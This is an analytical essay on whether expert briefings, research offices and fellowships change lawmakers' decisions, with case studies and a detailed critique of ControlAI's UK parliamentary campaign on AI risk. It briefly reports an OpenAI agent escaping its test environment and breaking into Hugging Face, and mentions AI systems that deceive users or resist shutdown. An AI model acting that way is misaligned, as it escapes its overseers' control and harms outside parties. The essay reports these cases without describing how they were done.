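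Many interviewees wanted an independent research body. But California already had offices that called themselves nonpartisan, and not everyone believed them. One interviewee pointed out that the Senate's research office ultimately answers to the Senate's political leaders, and said, "Just saying you're non-partisan doesn't make you non-partisan." The OTA addressed this problem by dividing its board evenly between the parties, so that neither could direct the office alone.

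Only three of the 24 were legislators, and several of the others worked in research, so it isn't surprising that they wanted more of it. They also said that on controversial subjects such as vaccine mandates, political calculations often outweighed research. If so, a better research office would help most on subjects where members are still free to make up their minds.

### Different research for each party

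A neutral office may be more valuable if the parties otherwise rely on different research. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang matched 424,199 references in American policy documents from 1995 to 2021 with a database of scientific publications. Democratic-controlled committees were 1.8 times as likely to cite research as Republican-controlled ones, and left-leaning think tanks were five times as likely as right-leaning ones. Only 5–6% of the cited papers appeared in both parties' documents (The Journalist's Resource, *Study reveals stark divide in how Democrats and Republicans cite science*).

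The overlap between the papers that Democrats and Republicans cite could be small even if neither party chose papers for political reasons. Suppose 10,000 papers are relevant to a subject, and Democrats cite 900 of them at random while Republicans cite 500 at random. On average, 45 papers would appear on both lists, or about 3% of the 1,355 papers cited by either party.

Changes of party control provide stronger evidence. When a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, it cited an average of 196 more papers over the next two-year term. Because this compares each committee with itself, the increase can't be explained by Democrats having run the more scientific committees. It could still reflect a change of subject, since the parties prefer to hold hearings on different topics. On the House energy committee, for instance, Democrats cited more studies on guns and e-cigarettes, while Republicans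 cited more on opioids and the cost of health insurance. Furnas and colleagues also caution that Republicans may use other kinds of evidence.

Even on the same subject, the parties' allies may ask different questions. The researchers compared two think-tank documents on the minimum wage, which together cited 62 papers but shared only one. The left-of-centre Urban Institute looked at who gains and loses income, and the Employment Policies Institute looked at jobs. A legislator needs to know about both, and an office with a bipartisan board is more likely to put both in the same report. Supporters of the OTA were proud that opposing sides in a debate often quoted its work.

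Republicans might not trust such an office now, and an adviser can't win both parties' trust just by declining to take sides. Furnas and colleagues surveyed nearly 3,500 people in and around government, including congressional staff, lobbyists and judges. In that survey, 61% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called the National Academies very trustworthy.

### Fellows who join an official's staff

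A fellowship places a specialist on an official's staff, usually for a year, at no cost to the official. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists and engineers to Congress since 1973. TechCongress, which started in 2016, places technologists there. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, sends specialists in AI, biosecurity and other emerging technologies to Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

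There is good reason to expect fellows to have more influence than visitors. A fellow can read a draft bill on the afternoon it arrives and spend a week improving it, which is the kind of help Hall and Deardorff think legislators need. Fellows also work alongside other staff, so their knowledge can spread informally, as it seems to have done between the office-mates in Zelizer's study. A Californian whom Ashtari and colleagues interviewed said that almost nobody on the committee staff had a scientific background and that science fellows could find and read studies that others could not. The state had nevertheless cut back the programme that supplied them.

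Evidence of what fellows change comes mostly from the fellows, their host offices and the programmes, typically as testimonials, lists of bills that fellows worked on, and the number who stay in government. This is reasonable evidence that offices value the help and that the programmes recruit people into public service, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the fellows. If a fellow drafts a bill on AI testing that becomes law, the office might otherwise have assigned the bill to another aide or copied the text from an advocacy group. An office that asks for an AI specialist also probably already plans to work on AI, so its later work on the subject may not be due to the fellow.

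A fellowship programme with more requests than fellows could measure its influence by using a lottery. If 60 offices wanted one of 30 fellows, the programme could randomly choose 30 offices to interview candidates first. Outside experts could later judge the bills and hearing questions from all 60 offices without knowing which had a fellow. Nobody seems to have run such a trial in Congress. Fong's study of members who joined new committees suggests that an expert colleague can influence votes, but those experts were elected legislators who could trade votes, while fellows are temporary aides.

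### Who pays for the fellows

Critics worry that a funder can gain influence over policy by paying the people who write it. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows, whose salaries came largely from the foundation Open Philanthropy, were working in congressional offices involved in AI legislation. The foundation, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had ties to leading AI companies. Some critics thought the fellows would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing and towards speculative catastrophes, or towards rules that suited the largest companies. That December, Politico reported that AI companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, had helped pay for AAAS fellows who worked on AI in the Senate.

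Horizon replied that it took no positions on policy and that funders had no say in choosing or placing fellows. AAAS said that the companies played no part in selecting its fellows. Host offices decide which fellows to accept and what work to give them, and can ignore their advice.

These replies answer the charge that funders give fellows orders, but they only partly address the broader worry. A foundation that pays for ten specialists in AI risk and none in consumer privacy has influenced which issues Congress will have time for, even if every fellow is fair. The organisers of Henry Manne's course for judges had a similar influence because they decided what it would teach. But offices without fellows don't necessarily get more neutral advice. The California interviewees said lobbyists filled the gap when the legislature lost its own experts.

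This kind of influence would be easier to judge if programmes published every fellow's funder, host office and areas of work. Researchers could then check whether offices hosting a programme's fellows moved towards its funder's preferred policies more than similar offices without them. The comparison would still be subject to selection bias, but it would be better evidence than the critics' suspicions or the programmes' assurances.

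### Permanent advice and single sessions

Permanent advice has not been shown to change more decisions than a single good session, and no study has compared the two directly in a legislature. The closest randomised evidence comes from the Canadian health departments, where adding a full-time adviser to a series of emails seemed to remove the emails' benefit. The tailored service for English health commissioners did no better than ordinary briefings. We can't infer much about Congress from either result, because those advisers had only a year or so to earn people's trust, but both are reasons not to assume that more contact is always better.

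The OTA's record shows that staff will use a permanent source heavily if they trust it. This matters because a permanent adviser can answer questions as they come up, while a visitor with one meeting has to guess what the official will need to know. But a permanent office costs far more than occasional briefings, and its reports can arrive too late or avoid the hardest subjects. It probably helps most when officials face a series of decisions on the same risk, and least when they need one specific fact before a vote.

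A fair test would recruit legislators who want help on the same technical subject. Researchers would give a random half one briefing, and the other half the same briefing plus an adviser they could call for two years. They would compare what the two groups understood, what amendments they wrote and how they voted. The GAO team could run this test without creating a new agency.

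## Case histories of briefings on climate, terrorism and epidemics

The best-known stories about briefings each concern one official and one decision. Researchers can't randomly assign whether a president reads a warning, so these cases have no control group. They have to infer what the official would have done without the briefing from the evidence surrounding the decision.

### How a single case can support a causal claim

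Suppose a minister sees slides about unsafe dams on Tuesday and orders repairs on Thursday. A researcher should first check when civil servants drafted the order. If they had already done so on Monday, the slides can't have prompted it. Emails and drafts from that week are also useful, because people wrote them before they knew the outcome. The minister can supply reasons that nobody wrote down, but ministers forget things and like to seem open to evidence. The researcher also has to check what else happened that week. If a dam burst abroad on Wednesday, the news may have mattered more than the slides.

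Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much each kind of evidence should count. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the slides caused the order, and then reads a memoir in which the minister credits them. If ministers would write this 80% of the time when the slides had persuaded them and 40% of the time when they had other reasons, the probability rises only to 33%. If the researcher instead finds a Monday draft rejecting the repairs and a Wednesday draft approving them and quoting the slides, and those drafts are ten times as likely if the slides caused the order as if they didn't, the probability rises to 71%.

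The researcher has to do this separately for what the official believed and for what the official did.

### Eleven slides for Boris Johnson

In January 2020, six months after Boris Johnson became the UK's prime minister, government scientists gave him a presentation on climate change. It had 11 slides, enough for perhaps half an hour. They included the Keeling curve, which tracks the rise of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, a graph showing more than 1°C of warming since 1850, and a chart of rising sea levels. Felton reported in February 2022, in *The 11 slides that convinced Boris Johnson the climate crisis is real*, that the website Carbon Brief had obtained the slides through a freedom of information request. Carbon Brief's editor called most of them "101 climate science".

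Johnson had expressed doubts about climate science for years as a newspaper columnist. In 2013 he suggested that the government take seriously the theories of Piers Corbyn, a weather forecaster who thinks the sun controls the climate. Full Fact's *Corbyn claim about Boris Johnson's climate change scepticism needs context* quotes the column, in which Johnson also denied being convinced that Corbyn was right. In 2015 he wrote that the fear that humans had caused that winter's warm weather was "without foundation". By 2017, as foreign secretary, he was telling reporters that Britain was lobbying the United States to take climate change "extremely seriously", according to DeSmog's *Boris Johnson*. That was government policy, so it is weak evidence of his private views.

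The best evidence that doubts remained in Downing Street comes from emails released with the slides. The Independent's *Slide show which convinced Johnson climate crisis is real in 2019* reports that the prime minister's office asked whether the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change were "scientists or not" and whether their reports were "worth taking note of". The headline misdates the presentation, since the article places these questions seven months after Parliament adopted its net-zero target in June 2019. An aide, rather than Johnson, may have asked the questions, but they suggest that nobody close to him had resolved these doubts by the time of the briefing.

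In 2021 Johnson called the session "a very important moment for me" and said that the sharp upward turn in the temperature graph was "very hard to dispute". The slides, which became public later, do contain such a graph. Net Zero Watch's *Boris's climate briefing* asks whether the slides were misleading but accepts that his beliefs seem to have changed in government, which a critic of climate policy had no obvious reason to concede.

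However, Johnson had a reason to tell a conversion story. He was about to host the 2021 UN climate summit in Glasgow, and the story gave him a graceful way to disown his old columns. The Green Party's co-leader, Carla Denyer, told The Independent that Johnson had realised how strongly the public favoured climate action. Claire O'Neill, a former climate minister, said in February 2020 that Johnson had told her he didn't "get" climate change (Lo, 2020, *9 times Boris Johnson showed he doesn't get climate change*). Johnson may have told her this before the briefing, and he had just removed her from running the summit, so her account is weak evidence either way.

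The evidence that the briefing changed policy is much weaker. Britain had a legally binding target of net-zero emissions by 2050 before Johnson took office, and had secured the Glasgow summit before he saw the slides. On 4 February 2020 he proposed ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035 instead of 2040, but civil servants would normally have started work on such an announcement well before the January briefing. That November he brought the date forward to 2030. In April 2021 his government set a target of cutting emissions by 78% from 1990 levels by 2035. The law required a new target by that June, and the government's statutory climate advisers had recommended this one. Johnson might have resisted it if he had still doubted the science, but he had good reasons to accept it anyway because he was hosting the summit and wanted other countries to promise more.

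The slides therefore probably strengthened Johnson's belief in human-caused warming, but British policy would quite possibly have been much the same without them. Johnson also said that he "got them to run through it all", so he may have been ready to change his mind. The slides might have had less effect on a prime minister who had not wanted to see them.

### The president's daily brief of 6 August 2001

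The President's Daily Brief is a set of six to eight short articles that CIA staff choose each day for the president and a few senior officials. On 6 August 2001, five weeks before al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush's brief included an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". According to Time, the article was one and a quarter pages long.

*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report on the attacks, includes the full text of the briefing. The analysts wrote that Bin Laden had wanted to strike the United States since 1997 and prepared operations years in advance, and that al-Qaeda members had lived in or travelled to the country for years. They had not been able to confirm a 1998 report that he wanted to hijack an aircraft to free a prisoner, but the FBI had since noticed suspicious activity "consistent with preparations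 for hijackings or other types of attacks". The analysts gave no date for an attack and recommended no action. They ended by noting that the FBI was conducting about 70 related investigations and, with the CIA, looking into a tip from May about a group planning attacks with explosives.

The article was the 36th on Bin Laden or al-Qaeda in Bush's daily brief that year, or about one every six days, but the first devoted to a possible attack inside the United States. Bush told the Commission that he already knew al-Qaeda was dangerous, that he took the article to be historical, and that he found the 70 investigations heartening. Two of the analysts who worked on it had wanted to convey that the threat was "both current and serious". If Bush's account is accurate, he remembered facts from the article but did not gather from it that the threat was current.

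He gave this account after the attacks, when he had a strong incentive to describe the warning as vague. The text partly supports him, since most of its dated evidence comes from 1993 to 1999. The National Security Archive's *Excerpts from April 8, 2004 Testimony of Dr. Condoleezza Rice* (2004) records a commissioner's complaint that the CIA had changed its account of the article's origin, first saying that one of its employees had initiated it and then, about a week later, that the president's questions had prompted it. The Commission concluded that Bush had asked several times whether any threats pointed to the United States, and that the CIA wrote the article with those questions in mind. So the warning reached an official who had asked about the subject, which should have helped.

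The Commission found almost no response. The article did not lead the National Security Council to meet about a possible domestic attack, and the Commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed that possibility again before 11 September. CIA director George Tenet visited Bush in Texas on 17 August but didn't recall talking about it. A version of the article for a wider group of officials kept the title but left out the hijackings, the New York surveillance and the 70 investigations.

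One explanation is that the article failed to persuade Bush that the danger was high enough for him to act. The government's behaviour that summer suggests another, that the domestic agencies were not prepared to respond. They had no plan for such threats, and nobody told them to make one. The agencies that worked overseas had what one official called a "playbook", and when intelligence pointed to targets abroad, the government closed its embassy in Yemen, moved warships out of port in Bahrain and worked with some 20 countries to disrupt al-Qaeda cells. At a meeting on 5 July, officials from several domestic agencies heard about the threat but understood that they could not send warnings to their field offices. An immigration official asked for a summary she could share and never received it.

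The Federal Aviation Administration is an even clearer example. Between May and the attacks, it gave airlines 27 special security briefings. Two covered hijackings overseas, none covered suicide hijackings, and no new security measures followed. Attorney General John Ashcroft also received several briefings and said he assumed the FBI was doing what was needed. Like Bush, he seems to have taken other people's work as a reason not to do more himself.

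A sharper article might therefore have alarmed the president without stopping the attacks. But it could have helped if it had led the White House to order that every al-Qaeda lead be treated as urgent. In late August an FBI analyst discovered that Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the hijackers, had entered the country in July. On 28 August she asked the New York office to look for him and marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. The attacks took place 14 days later. A White House order might have changed that label, though nobody can know whether the FBI would then have found him in time.

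### Imperial College's modelling in March 2020

On 16 March 2020 the Imperial College Covid-19 Response Team published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, a 20-page report on how the disease would spread under different policies. The team estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if nobody did anything. Isolating the sick and shielding the elderly would roughly halve the deaths but still leave hospitals with several times more critically ill patients than they could treat. The team concluded that suppressing the epidemic would require much stricter limits on contact. The same day, the government advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and a week later it ordered a lockdown.

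The predicted death toll alone can't explain why Imperial's briefing seemed to change national policy in a day, because the government had known about that figure for two weeks. The government's modelling committee, whose founders included Imperial's Neil Ferguson, had warned of more than 500,000 deaths in a report on 2 March, according to Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists*. Ten days later the government was still mainly asking people with symptoms to stay at home. Officials may have treated the warning as a remote worst case. The more useful part of Imperial's work was probably its comparison of policies, which suggested that the government's milder approach would overwhelm the hospitals.

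Imperial's influence is hard to separate from that of other scientists. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second report of the public inquiry she chaired into the pandemic, explains that the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gave the government a single consensus view from many experts. Chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance and chief medical officer Chris Whitty then presented the science to ministers. Johnson told the inquiry that they did this very well. This is some evidence that he found the advice clear, but he was praising two advisers' work over many months, not the presentation of one set of results.

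Hallett found that by mid-March the government had "clear and compelling advice" that the virus's exponential spread would cause an "unconscionable" loss of life. UnHerd (2025), which criticises her conclusions, traces that advice to the Imperial models. If that is right, the modelling probably contributed to the advisory restrictions of 16 March. But the lockdown came seven days later, after other evidence had arrived. By then, SAGE estimated that cases were doubling every three to four days and that London's intensive care units would be full within ten days, according to passages of the inquiry's report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025). Almost 300 people had died, more than 100 of them in the previous two days.

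Events abroad also provide a rival explanation. Italy extended its lockdown to the whole country on 9 March, and Spain and France followed within about a week. British ministers could see Italian hospitals on television and would have faced growing pressure to act even if Imperial had published nothing. Northern Ireland joined the lockdown at the same time as the rest of the UK, although Hallett found that nobody there synthesised SAGE's papers for ministers until late April. Its ministers evidently didn't need a detailed briefing on the models, though they may have been following the UK government's lead.

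The modelling may have affected the date of the lockdown more than whether it happened. When cases double every three to four days, a week's delay multiplies them by 3.4 to 5, and a one-day delay adds 19% to 26%. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that the inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. UnHerd says this estimate is not credible and cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3%. If the inquiry's estimate is even roughly right, a briefing that brought the decision forward by a day or two would have saved many lives, though the change would barely show in a comparison of Britain's policy with its neighbours'.

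The inquiry also concluded that earlier advice might have avoided a lockdown altogether. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that this depended on people starting to keep their distance, and to isolate when someone in their household had symptoms, before 16 March. A persuasive briefing in February might therefore have led to milder restrictions than the same briefing in March. Anyone who judged the briefings by how strict the resulting policy was would then have rated the February one as less successful.

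### A briefing for 1,200 people in Westminster

On 27 November 2025, ten British experts spoke at a National Emergency Briefing on climate and nature at Central Hall Westminster. They covered health, food, national security and the economy. The organisers, also called National Emergency Briefing, say they briefed more than 1,200 invited politicians and leaders from business, culture, faith, sport and the media. *UK's first National Emergency Briefing on the Climate & Nature*, a post on a discussion forum, reports that 81 MPs, or one in eight, and 52 members of the House of Lords signed up.

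Some people told one of the speakers that the panel was preaching to the choir. The speaker replied, in the Oxford Martin School's *What we told UK leaders about climate and nature*, that MPs badly underestimate the urgency of the problem. Fewer than 15 of 100 MPs surveyed knew that global emissions had to peak by 2025 for the world to have a chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. MPs therefore had plenty to learn, but those who chose to attend may already have known this. They could also have agreed with the speakers about climate change without knowing that date.

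The clearest parliamentary follow-up is an early day motion tabled on 14 May 2026, which UK Parliament's *National Emergency Briefing* (2026) lists with 95 signatures. Early day motions are statements that MPs can sign but that the House of Commons almost never debates. Signing one commits an MP to even less than cosponsoring a bill does, and some of the 95 would probably have signed a climate motion without the briefing. The organisers have also turned the evidence into a film, which communities were watching and discussing with their MPs by May 2026, according to Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *People's Emergency Briefing* (2026). The film brings the briefing to more people, but it isn't a change in government policy.

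The attendance list would allow a better test than counting signatures on a motion about the event itself. A researcher could match each MP who attended with an absent MP of the same party who had signed a similar number of climate motions before November 2025, and compare their questions, speeches and votes over the next year. The result could still reflect differences in enthusiasm that earlier signatures don't capture.

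### Which briefings become famous

The Johnson slides are famous because Johnson said they changed his mind. If he had forgotten the briefing, Carbon Brief would have had little reason to request the slides. Most briefings that fail give no one a reason to investigate them.

Selective reporting can make successful briefings look far more common than they are. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 briefings change an official's mind, and that journalists hear about half of the successes but only 1 in 100 of the failures. They would then have 10 successes and about 10 failures to write about. Someone who read every published story would conclude that briefings work half the time, when the true rate is 2%.

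Failures become famous mainly when a disaster follows. If al-Qaeda had not attacked, the article of 6 August would probably still be secret, along with the 35 before it. In June 2001 American officials feared an attack around the Fourth of July. They stayed on alert, and the day passed without incident. Few people remember that warning, or the many others that officials ignored without consequence. The well-known failures make officials look more negligent than a full record would, because they leave out the times when ignoring a warning was reasonable.

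In 2022 the activist Angus Rose went on hunger strike for 37 days to get MPs the briefing that Johnson had seen. Vallance and three other scientists gave it in Parliament. Policy Connect's *Sir Patrick Vallance briefs parliamentarians on climate change* says a Green MP and a member of the House of Lords hosted the session. A personal blog post, HedgehogCycling's *Vallance Briefing on Climate Science*, says about 70 MPs heard it on 11 July. Big Issue cites a newspaper report that none of the candidates to succeed Johnson as Conservative leader and prime minister attended. The session produced no story comparable to the celebrated conversion of Johnson, the only viewer at the first showing.

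### Drawing a fair sample

A fair sample would start from a list of briefings compiled without regard to their results, such as every session that a government's chief scientific adviser gave to ministers over two years, taken from office diaries. A broader list would include both widely reported events, such as the US Senate's closed-door AI forums, and ten-minute talks with junior ministers. Researchers would draw cases at random from the list, including those that nobody involved could remember.

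For each case, researchers would need to know what the official thought beforehand, what the adviser wanted and what the official did within a fixed period, such as a year. They should choose that period in advance, because given enough time an official will usually make some decision the adviser would welcome. Ministers' diaries might also provide a comparison group. If a minister cancelled some briefings only because of a vote or a train delay, researchers could check whether policy on those subjects changed as often as it did after briefings that went ahead.

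The sample would have to be fairly large. If only 2% of briefings change a decision, 50 randomly chosen cases would have a 36% chance of including no successes, and researchers would need about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They could request many of the slides under freedom of information laws, as Carbon Brief did, but a slide deck doesn't record what the minister believed the day before, so someone would have to ask at the time.

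## Briefings for lawmakers on AI risk since 2023

In July 2023 defence and intelligence officials gave the US Senate its first classified briefing on AI. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine private sessions called AI Insight Forums, where technology executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates spoke to senators. Universities, AI companies and campaign groups have also briefed lawmakers. Organisers have seldom measured what their audiences believed beforehand. By 2026 lawmakers were also hearing so much about AI from other sources that the effect of any one briefing was hard to isolate.

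### The Senate forums and other briefings in Congress

After the first forum, Schumer said that every speaker had raised a hand when he asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI. This was limited evidence of the speakers' views, because a company that expects regulation anyway loses little by agreeing and may gain influence over the details. Senator Josh Hawley did not attend because he objected to the largest technology companies advising Congress in private.

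The forums led to a roadmap for AI policy, which the four senators published in May 2024. Its best-known proposal was to raise federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year. A national commission had recommended the same figure in 2021, so the idea didn't come from the forums, though they may have helped the senators agree on it. The roadmap left most lawmaking to committees. More than two years later, Congress had still "done little to rein in the AI industry", as Cappelletti wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

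Stanford University runs a multi-day AI boot camp for congressional staff. It allows more time than a forum to explain how the technology works, and it reaches the aides who prepare members for hearings. Finding out whether it changes their work would require comparing what they write afterwards with the work of similar aides who did not attend.

House members held a roundtable on AI in April 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic briefed a House committee that year. Companies can tell Congress things about their own models that nobody else can, but they have a stake in the rules and can choose what to present. Lawmakers have more control when they ask the questions. Senators from both parties separately demanded information from OpenAI after one of its agents escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties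 question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

Congressional offices have a lot to learn. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who said that at least five offices they met in December 2024 were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. In February 2025 the advocate met a representative who didn't know that people can't simply inspect a large language model to see how it reaches its answers. The offices' surprise suggests that they heard something new, but not that they remembered or used it.

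### How ControlAI briefs parliamentarians

The best-documented series of AI briefings is ControlAI's in the UK. By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. About 42% were for MPs, 35% for members of the House of Lords and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament at first, so it wrote to people who had never heard of it. lgonza describes ControlAI's method as a funnel from first contact to a briefing, a signature, a public statement and finally action in Parliament.

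García Martínez reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that engineers do not program AI systems to deceive their users or resist being shut down. Party affiliation affected the meetings less than she had expected. It mattered more whether a parliamentarian had a background in computer science, an interest in problems such as climate change, or a child working in technology. This fits the idea that a new technical risk starts out less partisan than a familiar one.

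One parliamentarian interrupted a briefer to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now explains the practical options earlier in the conversation. A briefing can change what an official believes without giving them anything to do.

ControlAI asks parliamentarians to sign a statement of three short paragraphs. The first cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second says that specialised AI brings benefits but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, the signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

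Signing ControlAI's statement commits a parliamentarian to less than the campaign might suggest. The statement doesn't call for a ban on superintelligence, and it attributes the warning about extinction to other people. A Labour MP who signs is asking a Labour government to do what it has already promised. Still, several MPs and staffers had told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", and they were wrong. An organisation that softened its message on the advice of a few insiders could have done so unnecessarily.

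### What the 48.5% rate leaves out

By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed the statement, according to lgonza. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, with a reported conversion rate of about 48.5%.

That rate leaves out existing supporters, including those who signed by email without a meeting and those who signed in person before the meeting started. ControlAI is right to exclude them, since a briefing can't persuade someone who has already signed, but they seem to be part of the total of 125. If each of the 160 meetings had been with a different, uncommitted politician, a rate of 48.5% would give about 78 signatures. The other 47, more than a third of the total, would have come from people who weren't persuaded by a briefing. This is a rough estimate, because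 some meetings may have been follow-ups and others may have included several politicians.

The rate also excludes everyone who ignored or declined an invitation. lgonza calculates that the 125 signatories are 8.9% of all UK parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400. If ControlAI invited all of them, the 78 who signed after a briefing would be less than 6% of those invited.

### Comparison with eight other campaigns

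lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. The authors declare this conflict of interest and invite criticism, but they also recommend that donors give ControlAI more money, so their judgements deserve a careful check.

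Two of the eight campaigns are hard to compare with the rest. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, not politicians, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited 1,152 local councillors in about two months. The table shows the other six, with yearly rates calculated from lgonza's totals and staffing estimates.

| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters and period | Per year | Per year for each parliamentary worker |
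|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on AI | 125 parliamentarians, 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| The Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 MPs, 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs, 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians, 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters opposing net-zero policies | About 50 MPs, 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
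| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130 MPs at its peak, 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups | 375 parliamentarians, 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |

ControlAI's lead in lgonza's table depends on counting peers as well as MPs. About half of ControlAI's Westminster signatories were peers, who never face an election, while the People's Pledge recruited only MPs. ControlAI recruited roughly 35 MPs a year, the same as Zero Hour, whose total includes 192 MPs, and far fewer than the People's Pledge.

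ControlAI's rate also depends on the start date. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez began asking parliamentarians to support the statement in September 2024. Counting from September lowers the rate from 94 a year to about 75. The rates per worker are even less certain, because Zero Hour's would be higher than ControlAI's if Zero Hour had only one parliamentary worker instead of two. ControlAI also had between 9 and 15 staff in total, some of whom presumably helped the three who briefed UK politicians.

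Comparing a young campaign's average with an old one's is also misleading if both recruit their easiest supporters first. Zero Hour may have grown much faster in its first 16 months than in its fifth year. But lgonza deliberately chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which makes the comparison harder for ControlAI. Most of those campaigns also started with a familiar issue, famous supporters or founders who knew Parliament well.

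The comparison is decent evidence that a few people can collect parliamentary signatures quickly by asking for meetings, but not that the briefings changed minds, since the lawmakers who signed could have already agreed. The Big Ask led to a climate law within three and a half years, and the People's Pledge contributed to the Brexit referendum. lgonza acknowledges that ControlAI has achieved nothing comparable.

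### From signatures to a bill

Fewer politicians reached each later stage of ControlAI's campaign. lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk that came out of the briefings, about one for every six signatories. On 18 March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed amendment NC12 to the government's cyber security bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it.

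NC12 would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. It would also have required a report on what could cause such an emergency, including superintelligent AI. The Commons had not yet considered NC12 when lgonza wrote about it in May.

That September Sobel went further and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had written it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Hall and Deardorff call this kind of help a legislative subsidy. Sobel had already argued for regulation in December 2025, in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. ControlAI may have persuaded him initially, but by 2026 its help with drafting was probably more useful to him than another briefing.

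More than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter on 11 September asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban on superintelligence and seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The letter's demands went much further than the original statement's, so it is better evidence that ControlAI has committed supporters. But the government said it didn't support the bill.

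Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first main debate, for 13 November. A backbencher's bill seldom becomes law without the government's support, and MPs often introduce one to draw attention to an issue, as MLex notes in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The government was planning different legislation. In July a minister told the Lords about a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

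### Other reasons for a parliamentarian to sign

Some parliamentarians had worried about AI long before ControlAI existed. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and to prevent its development in the UK. The peer described a lifelong interest in the subject and recalled first speaking about it in their 20s. ControlAI writes in its *2025 Impact report* that it "sparked" two Lords debates. ControlAI may well have helped bring this one about, but it can't have been the original source of this peer's concern.

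ControlAI's UK subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and lgonza estimates that these alone produced between 5 and 10 signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails for each signature, compared with about two meetings for each signature at the reported rate. This may understate the emails' effect. If 30 constituents' emails about AI led an MP to accept a briefing, and the MP then signed, the signature would count towards the briefing.

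Colleagues' signatures probably also mattered. García Martínez reports that the first ten supporters were the hardest to recruit, numbers then grew steadily, and after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread by itself. Supporters introduced ControlAI to colleagues, and some parliamentarians got involved without any contact from the group. This pattern is consistent with lawmakers taking cues from colleagues, but the briefers were also getting better at explaining the issue and AI was in the news more often, which could also explain the growth.

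ControlAI could help separate these causes by publishing the date of every invitation, meeting and signature, without names if necessary. If colleagues were the main influence, signatures should cluster among politicians who share a party, committee or region with an earlier signatory, but if news was, signatures should rise everywhere at once.

World events are the other obvious explanation. García Martínez herself points to sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, one speaker cited a cyberattack that Anthropic had disclosed the month before and described as almost entirely AI-driven (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

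The timing partly supports ControlAI. It had collected all 125 signatures before an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and before the alarm that followed that September. Those events may help explain the letter of 11 September, but not the original signatures. lgonza also argues that ControlAI must have been the main cause because only in the UK had parliamentarians spoken out so strongly. That argument was reasonable in May 2026, though weak because it compares a few countries that differ in many ways. By September, dozens of members of the US Congress were calling for urgent action on AI, and the immediate cause was a social media post.

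### Industry's access to ministers

ControlAI mostly talks to backbenchers, while AI companies talk to the ministers who decide government policy. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from October 2024 to December 2025. ControlAI had about one meeting with ministers in that time. More than 50 organisations in the industry had access to ministers, and 12 of them also hired outside lobbying firms.

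Ministers at the department responsible for AI policy held 314 such meetings, or almost five a week. lgonza gives the ratio of industry to other voices there as 8.7 to 1, which would mean about 36 meetings with everyone else. Elsewhere lgonza gives that number as 28, fewer than the 37 meetings that Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had alone.

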